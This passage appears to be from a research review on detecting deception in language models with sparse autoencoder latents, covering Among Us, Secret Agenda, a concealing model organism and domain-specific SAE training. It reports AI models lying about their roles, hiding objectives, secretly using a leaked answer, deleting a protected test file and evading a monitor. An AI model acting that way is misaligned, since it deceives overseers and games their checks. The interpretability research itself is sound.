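The last latent is informative but ranks players in the wrong direction, since reversing it would give 0.818. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to people analysing deception rather than practising it. Crewmates spend their meetings analysing deception. A searcher who picked this latent for its label would have flagged the wrong players. Four honesty latents scored exactly 0.500, the score of a latent that never fires.

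The two high scores show that the dictionary contains something useful, but not necessarily a latent for lying. The model's instructions state whether it is an impostor, and impostors also kill and fake tasks, so a latent could separate the roles without representing any false statement. Comparing impostors' false statements with the true ones they sometimes make to gain trust would have been a stricter test.

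Steering with the top latents did not make impostors more honest. At low strengths the impostors behaved as usual, and at high strengths they began to hallucinate. Some of these latents detected impostors, so the failure isn't obviously due to a missing concept. The experiment doesn't show whether the latents merely accompany deception, contribute to it alongside several others, or would have worked with a better steering method.

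### Secret Agenda

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a more discouraging search in *The Secret Agenda*. They wrote a transcript of a party game about politics that stops when the other players ask the model which side it is on. The model is secretly the Fascist leader and will probably lose if it admits this. They tested each of 38 models 2 to 30 times, and every model lied at least once.

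On a small Gemma 2 model, they looked up Gemma Scope latents by label and checked whether the latents fired during the lies. Those for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most examples. Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

The latents' failure to activate is consistent with all the explanations. Gemma Scope's training text contains plenty of writing about betrayal but probably little in which an assistant lies about its own role, so there may be no latent for that. Such a latent may also exist under an unrelated label, in which case the researchers would have missed it because they chose latents by label. They could have tested the labels by comparing games in which the model lied with matched games in which it told the truth. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that on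 Gemma 2 27B, a larger model in the same family, dense probes had no clear advantage over classifiers trained on Gemma Scope latents, which is some evidence that the labels are part of the problem.

The researchers also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's dictionary. They turned more than 100 deception-related latents down and up, but the model kept lying about its side. As a control, they turned down a latent for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

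Bananas are an easier case than deception, so the control doesn't rule out latents for deception. If several latents represent the lie, turning down one leaves the rest. Some of the lie may also be in the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues, for example, add that error back unchanged when they steer, so changing the latents can't remove whatever it contains. Turning down large groups of latents together, then also removing the error, would help distinguish these possibilities.

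DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 70B a set of 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses into engagement (making the trade), refusal, and an intermediate group. They averaged each latent's activity separately over the engagement and refusal cases, then ranked the latents by the difference. In plots of latent activity, the engagement and refusal cases formed separate clusters, both with an unlabelled dictionary for the 70B model and with a labelled one for an 8B model.

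The top latents in the 8B dictionary were labeled as quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. These labels make this result weaker evidence of deception features. The contrast worked, but it mostly found the subject of the prompts. An illegal trade need not involve a lie, and the comparison doesn't separate deceiving from trading. The same procedure would be informative if both groups made the trade, and one later admitted using the inside information while the other denied it.

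### A model trained to hide its objective

Anthropic has published a version of Llama 3.3 70B deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it does so. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up on the researcher's earlier search for latents that separate concealment from confession.

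The earlier search used 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response to a prompt concealed the objective and the other disclosed it. Hoffend ran each response through the model without its prompt, averaged the activations over its tokens and passed the average through a public SAE trained on the original Llama. After a correction for the number of latents tested, 43 latents activated reliably more strongly on the concealing responses. One fired on stock phrases in which an AI describes itself, and another on praise for the question followed by a change of subject.

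Hoffend also ran the same responses through the original Llama and, in the follow-up, through the model at three stages of training. The model learned from documents about the biases in the first stage, learned to exploit them in the second, and learned to resist questioning in the third. The table gives each of four latents' average strength on concealment minus its average on confession.

| Latent | Original Llama | Documents | Exploitation | Resisting questions |
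|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the two deflection latents emerge only when the model learns to resist questioning. That fits latent 6725 well, but half of the final difference for latent 53054 was already present in the original Llama. The original model had no objective to hide, so at least that half must come from the wording of the responses. The comparison with the original model is the most useful part of the design, because without it all 43 latents would look like products of the deceptive training.

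Even latent 33404, which does depend on training, may not represent concealment. The model was reading finished responses with no user or question, so it was not concealing anything. The pairs also appear to come from the data used to train the model to resist questioning, so the last column partly measures its reaction to familiar text. Hoffend did not steer with the latents and describes the results as correlations.

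Averaging activations across a response before encoding them can also hide latents. Suppose a direction has a strength of 2 on one token of a 100-token response and is absent from the rest, and its latent has an encoder offset of −0.1. Encoding each token separately gives the latent an activation of 1.9 on that token. In the average, the direction's strength is only 0.02, which is too small to overcome the offset, so the latent stays at zero. An SAE trained on averages, like the one from Der and colleagues, at least receives the kind of input it was trained on.

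If such a search had found nothing, it would have been unclear whether the dictionary lacked the concept or the test was poor. The SAE learned from activations recorded before the model's later training, so a concept added by that training would have no latent of its own. Fixing that requires activations from the altered model, but may not require new text.

### Transcoders and secret-keeping

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. This lets researchers trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) uses ready-made transcoders for Qwen3-4B and cites earlier work for the training details.

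In each of 100 prompts, the researchers gave the model a random password, told it to keep the password hidden and then asked for it. Starting from words such as "private" and "confidential", they followed the connections towards the output and noted latents related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept the 112 latents for which steering changed whether the model revealed the password.

Turning down the ten latents that occurred most often made the model reveal the password in every case where it had withheld it. Turning down just two of them, for obscuring information and for secrets, had the same effect, while pairs drawn from the other eight succeeded 45.8% of the time on average. The results show that the latents affect secret-keeping, but the researchers had selected all ten, including those in the comparison pairs, for having such an effect. The steering was also extreme. It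 subtracted five times a latent's strength, leaving it at −4 times its original value, although a latent's strength is normally never negative.

Turning the ten latents up made the model withhold the password in 21% of the cases where it had originally revealed it, but also made it reveal the password in 50% of the cases where it had originally withheld it. The 21% may include broken output, because any response without the password counted as deceptive.

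The main problem for someone looking for deception is that Lim and colleagues define it as withholding information on a user's instruction. A model can do this without creating a false belief, for example by openly declining to give out a password. The study is a good test of whether a dictionary has latents for secrecy, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary has any for lying. A second set of prompts, in which the model denies that there is a password, would test this directly.

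### A concept that seems to be missing

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a search of this kind on a much larger scale. Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An automated pipeline generated contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts, including deception, and selected the matching latents. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a latent's peak strength was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

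In one of the remaining transcripts, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to score its work.

Anthropic separately examined two internal coding sessions in which early versions of the model covered up their actions. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it without saying so, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this. Anthropic selected these sessions because of what the model did in them, so they don't show how often the latents fail to fire during deception. But they are good evidence that such latents can fire when a model itself deceives, not only on stories about deception.

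Anthropic's steering results also help explain some of the failures above. Strongly amplifying a latent for a forbidden act often suppressed the act, because the model detected a problem and refused. In some settings, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Testing at a single steering strength can therefore mislead, and the odd result on Qwen3-4B may be an example.

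In another transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Anthropic also read the activations with a model trained to describe them in words. On about 10% of the tokens, the descriptions mentioned a grader who might check the work, though the model that deleted the file never wrote about one. SAE latents for rule-breaking were active, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. It suspects the SAE may have been too small to learn one.

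This is the only search described here with good evidence that a particular concept is missing from a dictionary. That evidence came from applying a second method to the same activations. The descriptions can include invented details, so a dense probe for grader awareness would have strengthened the evidence.

### When to train on new text

Someone who only wants to know whether a model misbehaves may not need a dictionary. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator various tools for finding hidden behaviours implanted in 56 models. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only prompts and responses.

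For someone who does need latents, these steps run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Check that the model really deceives in the test cases, and that matched honest cases exist with similar topics and wording. Otherwise, fix the test first.
2. Run a contrast search over the whole dictionary, ignoring labels. If one latent or a small group also separates new cases of a different kind, and stays quiet on honest discussion of lying, the existing dictionary is enough for detection. If the labels are wrong, relabel those latents using passages from the test domain. To claim that the latents contribute to the deception, steer them at several strengths, alone and together.
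3. If no latent works, train a dense probe on the same activations and test it on kinds of deception that it has not seen. If the probe also fails, try other layers or better examples. Training an SAE on more text is a poor bet at this point, because nothing yet indicates that these activations contain the concept.
4. If the probe succeeds, check whether the model has changed since the dictionary was trained. If it has, collect fresh activations and retrain on the old text before paying for new text.
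5. If the probe succeeds on an unchanged model and the dictionary's training text contains few situations like the test cases, new training text is worth its cost.

The last step applies most clearly to a chat model whose dictionary was trained on web pages. It applies less to Goodfire's dictionaries, which were trained on conversations, though a million ordinary chats may contain very few in which the assistant has something to hide.

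## What changes when text from the target domain is added

The best controlled evidence on adding new text concerns refusal, not deception. Refusal is a convenient stand-in because, like an assistant's lies, it is a chat-model behaviour that web text rarely shows. It also has a known direction in activation space, which deception lacks, so researchers can check how well a dictionary captures it.

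### Chat logs against web text

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained two SAEs on the residual stream about halfway through Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. One used text from the Pile and the other used text from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. To keep the formatting alike, the researchers wrapped each Pile passage in the markers that Qwen uses for a user's instruction.

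The refusal direction is the average activation at the last token of harmful instructions minus the same average for harmless ones, computed from 64 pairs of instructions. Earlier work had shown that this direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

To get each SAE's version of the direction, they passed the same activations through the SAE and subtracted the averages again. The decoder offset cancels, which leaves

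$$\hat r = W_d\left(\bar f_{\text{harmful}}-\bar f_{\text{harmless}}\right).$$

Each latent contributes its own direction, scaled by how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions. The chat SAE's version was closer to the true direction in angle and in squared error.

The researchers then tested how few latents were needed to approximate the refusal direction. They ranked the latents by the size of their contribution, kept the top *k*, and refitted the weights to match the true direction as closely as possible. One latent from the chat SAE came closer than the top 32 from the web-text SAE. Someone searching for refusal could therefore find it in a single latent of the chat SAE, but would have to combine dozens from the web-text SAE.

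The chat SAE's two largest contributors fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, the largest contributor fired on formatting tokens that often came at the end of a reply, and the second largest fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers call these interpretations shallow. They also used chat logs to interpret both sets of latents, which may have made the web-text latents look less coherent than they are.

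In the autoencoder trained on web text, the latent best aligned with refusal fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent harm in general. The researchers attribute this to frequency, since web text often mentions harm but seldom contains harmful instructions. A similar gap in training text may explain why Gemma Scope's deception latents mostly did not activate in the *Secret Agenda* games.

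Two more SAEs, trained on the base model (Qwen before chat training), helped separate the effect of the text from that of the model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat logs captured the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. For refusal, changing the text would therefore have helped more than collecting fresh activations on the old text. This counts against the earlier suggestion to collect fresh activations first when a model has changed since its SAE was trained, at least for concepts specific to conversations.

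An SAE trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE. This makes sense because the refusal direction is taken from the end of the instruction. But a lie occurs in the reply, so training on instructions alone may help less with deception.

These results come from one small model, one type of SAE and one training run per dataset, so another run could give a ratio quite different from 32 to 1.

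### The cost on ordinary text

The researchers also tested each SAE on both kinds of text. The last column gives the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activation.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
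| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Training on chat logs instead of web text raised explained variance on chats by about 6 points and lowered it on web text from 80.8% to 74.2%. The effect on prediction was less even, with the added loss on web text more than doubling. These averages come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens per test. They also reveal little about any single concept, since a 6-point gain doesn't show that one latent now captures what previously took more than 32.

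The cost can be much larger. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, started with an SAE trained on educational web pages and adapted it to United Nations debates in several ways, each with a billion tokens of debates. These are their results for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, as shares of variance explained:

| Method | Web text | UN debates |
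|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Continue training the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| Add 1,024 latents and train only those | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Train a second SAE of 1,024 latents on the errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Continuing to train the whole SAE gave the best score on the debates but made the SAE much worse on web text, where it explained less of the variance even though it used 81 latents per token instead of 50.

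Koriagin and colleagues propose the last method. They freeze the general SAE, train a small SAE to reconstruct its error *x* − *x̂* on the new text, and add the two outputs together. The method also raised explained variance on chemistry text (from 0.571 to 0.716) and Russian text (from 0.455 to 0.725). However, adding latents to the general SAE did almost as well on the debates.

Training on the general SAE's reconstruction errors seems useful for finding concepts that make up only a small part of the activation. In the false-promise example, the component that might represent falsity made up about 2% of the activation's squared length but 90% of the error's. But this method finds only what the general SAE fails to reconstruct. If several existing latents together already reconstruct the part of the activation that represents a lie, little error remains to learn from.

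### Harmful biology

Anthropic tried oversampling text about biological weapons, a subject where missing a concept could be dangerous. Even its SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few that were specific to the subject. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. According to the September 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted a harmful biology prompt fired on text about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the spread of viral particles.

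This is the closest precedent for adding deception text, and it worked on a large commercial model. But the researchers present it as preliminary and give examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell how many specific latents appeared, how much text that took, or which general latents the SAE lost.

In the companion note *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained linear classifiers on either SAE latents or raw activations to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets were several synthetic ones and one written by people. Oversampling biology text in the SAE's training data improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one.

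One explanation is that synthetic prompts resemble each other in ways unrelated to harm. The researchers found a latent that fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic sets, mostly in harmless examples, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. Removing it lowered performance on some synthetic sets but made no difference on the human-written prompts. Synthetic deception text could easily have a similar quirk, for instance if the honest characters all speak in shorter sentences.

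Latents had a modest advantage over raw activations. They did about as well or slightly better on most synthetic sets, provided the classifier used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The advantage was clearer on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where latents from a dictionary trained on a mix of 90% biology text reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. On human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet.

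Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the others. They suggest that this is because the sparsity penalty makes every latent fire slightly too weakly, which leaves a little of each represented concept in the error. A classifier that works on the error therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a latent for the concept.

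According to the note, if the model learned to use tags marking the human's and assistant's turns, the texts used to train the SAE and the classifier also need those tags. The classifier performed better when its data included them.

### What an in-domain score proves

*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained medical SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of their error was linearly predictable from the activation. Their latents had labels such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while listed examples from Gemma Scope included the words "often" and "get".

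The labels suggest that the dictionary gained medical content. The variance score is weaker evidence, because an SAE usually does better on the kind of text it trained on. The two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 each had an advantage of about 6 points on that kind of text, even though neither specialized in a subject.

Some of the 15–20% could also reflect exam formatting rather than medical content. Nearly all of the 195,000 examples were multiple-choice exam questions, which the researchers put into one uniform layout. An SAE trained on that layout can learn to reconstruct the recurring parts of every question very efficiently, but Gemma Scope was not trained on it. Testing both SAEs on history questions in the same layout, and on doctors' notes in a different one, would separate the effect of the formatting from that of the medical content. The researchers report no score on general text, and they tested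 the labels on questions from the same collection they used for training.

The amount of training is another reason for caution. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, training on 50 million activations gave good reconstruction but not a stable dictionary.

An SAE can improve its score without learning new concepts. *Domain specific SAEs* tested three ways of adapting to textbooks in a single subject, using Gemma 2B and 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The three methods were continuing to train a general SAE, training a small SAE from scratch, and training a small SAE on the general SAE's errors. The first two recovered slightly more of the model's prediction performance than the third. But continued training left the latents almost identical to the old ones, and they fired on the same passages. It apparently shifted every latent slightly towards the subject instead of creating latents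 for it.

The SAE trained on errors had the lowest score of the three but the most useful latents, so choosing by score would have meant picking the wrong method for finding new concepts. Its latents activated less often on web text and were less similar to existing latents. Two people rated randomly chosen latents for how specific they were to the subject, without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated those from the error-trained SAE higher than those from the SAE trained from scratch.

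This result seems to conflict with the one from the UN debates, where continued training changed the SAE enough to damage it. The amount of text may explain the difference. Koriagin and colleagues used at least a hundred times as much, and a small amount may barely change the latents while a large amount overwrites them.

For deception, the comparable mistake would be to train on a few million tokens of lies, see explained variance rise on similar lies, and conclude that the dictionary now covers deception. Checking how many latents are new, and what text outside the training data activates them, would be more informative.

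### Retrieving text from a small seed

Large collections of relevant text don't exist for every concept. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from a small sample instead and use it to find more. Their recipe for what they call Specialized SAEs has three steps:

1. Collect a small seed set. For physics, it was 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
2. Search a large general collection for similar passages. They retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
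3. Continue training a general SAE on the retrieved text.

They compared several ways to search. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval turns each passage into a vector meant to capture its meaning and looks for nearby vectors. TracIn estimates whether training on a passage would also lower the SAE's loss on the seed, by multiplying the two loss gradients:

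$$\text{score}(z,z')=\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z'),$$

where *z* is the candidate passage and *z′* is the seed. A positive score means that a small training step on *z* should also help with *z′*. Because computing gradients for a whole collection is expensive, the researchers first cut it to 1% with one of the other methods.

Training on text from any of these searches gave better reconstruction of physics text than further training on general web text. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and reranking its results with TracIn helped only a little more. BM25 did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written as instructions. Repeated training on the seed itself similarly improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests that the SAE was learning what physics papers look like. The physics results are averages over three training runs, and dense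 retrieval also beat BM25 in an experiment on toxic text.

To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues looked at which words each latent makes the model more likely to produce. After training on text selected by dense retrieval, the latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers. This result and the finding that continued training creates few new latents come from the same layer of Gemma 2B. They can both be true, because a latent's output direction could shift towards physics words while the latent still fires on the same text.

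The most practical test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so it mostly learned gender. The researchers removed the latents that carried gender and measured accuracy on whichever of four groups, one of them female professors, the classifier handled worst. They then retrained the classifier without those latents, still on the biased data. They repeated the test with a general SAE cut to an eighth of its width, to imitate a dictionary with many missing concepts.

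| SAE | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialized SAE led by 12.5 points at first, but retraining reduced the gap to half a point. A large advantage remained only with the cut-down dictionary. Targeted text seems to help most when the existing dictionary is poor, which is a good reason to search that dictionary thoroughly first.

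### Giving more weight to badly rebuilt tokens

Even retrieved text has common and rare concepts, and an SAE trained on it will favour the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also changed the loss. Instead of the average over a batch of *N* tokens, their alternative, tilted empirical risk minimisation, minimises

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right),$$

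where *L_i* is the usual SAE loss on token *i* and *t* sets the amount of tilt. Near *t* = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as *t* grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

Suppose a batch has four tokens, three with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 5. The average is 2. At *t* = 1 the tilted loss is 3.67, and at *t* = 10 it is 4.86. The effect on training is easier to see from each token's share of the gradient:

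$$w_i=\frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}.$$

Each token has a 25% share under ordinary training, but at *t* = 1 the badly reconstructed token's share rises to 95%. If its loss is high because it contains a rare concept with no latent, training now strongly pushes the SAE to learn a latent for that concept.

In a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, latents from tilted training covered more of the rare words, and their labels predicted their activity better than labels did for the ordinary Specialized SAE. The ordinary Specialized SAE reconstructed physics text better than the baseline but was no easier to interpret. Tilting also made the latents broader, so they were more likely to detect a concept but gave less precise control over it. High tilt can make training slow and numerically unstable.

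Tilting may not help with deception, though Muhamed and colleagues name detecting deception as a possible use. It favours tokens with a high loss, whether or not they contain anything rare, so a token that is reconstructed well except for a weak sign of deception would count for less than before. The false promise in the worked example had a loss of only 0.29. In a batch with three other tokens at a loss of 1, tilting at *t* = 1 would cut its share of the gradient from 25% to 14%.

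### Old latents in new places

Evidence also suggests that a web-text dictionary already contains much of what a chat model uses. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text. Applying these SAEs to chats instead of general text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3.

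*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* gave earlier evidence for the same conclusion, but its main tests used web text. The newer experiment tests changes in both the text and the model.

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing latents fire, rather than creating new concepts. On the 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, the two models shared only 10–50% of their active latents, yet the SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well. If deception works the same way, a chat model that lies to its user might reuse latents learned from stories about human liars.

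Their refusal results are less encouraging for anyone searching for features. On Gemma 2 2B, the single best latent from the web-text dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the refusal direction. A combination of 64 latents reached 0.51, which still leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. The web-text latents clearly contribute to refusal, but the dictionary may be missing much of it. SAEs trained on the chat models with chat text also reconstructed activations on chats better in every setting, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

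A larger dictionary may do better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained only on text like GPT-4o's pretraining data, to study chat versions of the model. Galichin and colleagues cite it for finding latents for misaligned "personas" that already existed in the base model. The dictionary was 64 times as wide as the ones for Qwen 1.5, so by the frequency rule it should be able to represent much rarer concepts without targeted text.

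Google DeepMind combined the two approaches in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), training SAEs on pretraining text and then on conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. Using the model's own replies avoids a weakness of LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose replies come from many models. Cho and colleagues found some evidence that it matters which model wrote the text. The overlap between paired SAEs for Pythia 2.8B fell from 29% to 23% when a smaller Pythia model wrote the training text. Continued training also keeps the old and new latents easy to compare, though the textbook experiment suggests they may be nearly the same.

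### Which effects hold up

Adding text from the target domain improves reconstruction of that text, a result well replicated across several model families, SAE types and subjects. There is less evidence for worse reconstruction of general text, but two separate groups measured it on different Qwen models. There is also fair evidence that the choice of text matters more than whether the activations come from the base or the chat model. This held for one direction in the refusal experiment and for explained variance across six models in the drift study.

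The most striking result, one chat latent outperforming 32 web-text latents, comes from a single pair of SAEs. The drift study also found that web-text latents reconstruct refusal poorly on another model, but it did not include the same test on its chat-trained SAEs. Anthropic's evidence that oversampling creates more specific latents is qualitative, and the case for tilted training comes from one group.

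It is much less clear that targeted text helps detect a concept in realistic cases. Oversampling did not help on human-written biology prompts, and the gain on biographies nearly disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier. At best, then, adding deception text should make deception easier to find and read in the dictionary, but it may not improve detection.

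## Which texts contain deception, and what theory-of-mind material leaves out

Adding text to the training mix helps only if the target concept is active in the model while it processes that text. Researchers could arrange this easily for refusal, because harmful instructions in a chat format reliably make a chat model refuse. Deception is harder, partly because people use the word for several different things, and partly because a lot of text about deception doesn't contain any deception.

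### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This is narrower than causing or maintaining a false belief in general. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without representing what its owner believes. Of these examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic deception, because the player bluffs based on what the opponent will conclude and would play differently against someone likely to conclude something else.

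*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) leaves intent out of its definition. It calls a model's output deceptive if the output contradicts information in the model's training data or prompt, and if a credulous reader acting on it would help the model carry out its instructions. This definition is easier to apply, but it would also count a habit like the dog's whining as deception.

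Lying is a separate category, which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define in *Did you lie?* as making a false statement while believing it to be false, whether or not the speaker means to deceive. Several kinds of case meet one of these definitions but not another.

A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is making an honest mistake, not lying or deceiving. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) argues that most earlier work conflates such errors with intentional deception.

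When a model writes a story in which a butler lies to a detective, the model does not deceive the reader, who knows the story is fiction. The model may still have to represent the lie to write the scene well.

A true statement can mislead. In Among Us, an impostor may accurately describe another player's movements to draw suspicion away from itself. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count this as deception without lying. Because the description is true, there is no reason to expect a latent for false statements to fire on it.

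Silence can also mislead, as when someone selling a house doesn't mention that the roof leaks, though openly declining to answer usually doesn't. Text that deceives only by omission contains no false statements, so it is hard to say which tokens a latent should fire on.

A model "sandbags" if it deliberately gets maths questions wrong so that its evaluators will underestimate it. The evaluators' false belief would be about the model, even though its answers are about maths.

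Trained denials are the hardest case to classify. Chat models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have, and Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether the models are aware of this. The denials mislead people, but the model may represent neither the truth nor the user's belief.

Researchers also sort lies by form, subject and motive. DolusChat, the collection that Moustafa and colleagues used to train their classifiers, has about 65,000 examples, divided roughly evenly among fabrication, omission and exaggeration. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, varies the subject and the motive. In one part, a model has to convince the user of a falsehood about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a fine-tuned model hides that it knows the user's gender. In a third, a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

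These types may have little in common inside a model. For example, classifiers trained on DolusChat did worse than chance on the denials of hazardous knowledge. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. The program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any component specific to discovered attacks. By default, they expect the more reflexive kinds of deception to run on separate mechanisms. If so, text with one type of deception will produce latents for that type only, and finding latents for several types will require several kinds of text.

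### The argument for theory-of-mind text

Theory of mind means representing what another agent believes, wants or knows. The classic test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. As *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) explains, the right answer depends on a belief that differs from what the test-taker knows.

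Such stories are tempting as training text. They are easy to generate in bulk, and their correct answers are known. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner also linked the task to deception. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that a deceiver has to conceive of the target's wrong belief as a sub-goal in a plan. The case for using the stories has three premises:

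1. To deceive someone, a model must represent what that person believes.
2. The same representation is active when the model reads false-belief stories and similar tasks.
3. An SAE trained on activations from those texts will learn latents for it.

#### Does deceiving require a model of the target?

Strategic deception requires theory of mind, almost by definition. Some evidence also suggests that the two abilities develop together. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) found that GPT-4 and similar models could both understand false beliefs and induce them in other agents, while earlier models did not understand deception strategies. But the newer models were also better at most other things, so the two abilities may have appeared together because of general improvement.

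Habit can produce the same behaviour without any model of the target. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may just have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for some people.

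Taylor and Bergen tested whether models mislead out of fixed habit. They had 18 models play a two-player game in which one player wins at the other's expense. Each model chose A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player moved. In a second version, the other player had already moved, so a false message could not affect the outcome. Eleven models misreported their choice significantly more often in the first version.

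This makes a fixed habit unlikely for those eleven models, but it does not establish that they represented the other player's belief. A model could have learned from accounts of games that bluffs come before the opponent's move. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about the models' internal processes. The premise is even weaker for trained denials, because a model can deny something reflexively without tracking what the user believes.

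#### Do false-belief stories activate it?

Three studies traced how models answer questions about characters' beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model tags each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance, and stores the tags together at the word for the drink. When asked about a character's belief, the model uses the tags to look back and retrieve the right drink. If the story mentions that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another tag, which it uses to add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs.

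In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used shorter texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. They found a small part of the activation that holds the colour and swapped it between examples. The swap changed answers about the real cup about as much as answers about Anna's belief, so this part does not mark the colour as a belief. The model separates belief from fact at the question, where another part of the activation selects which colour to read out.

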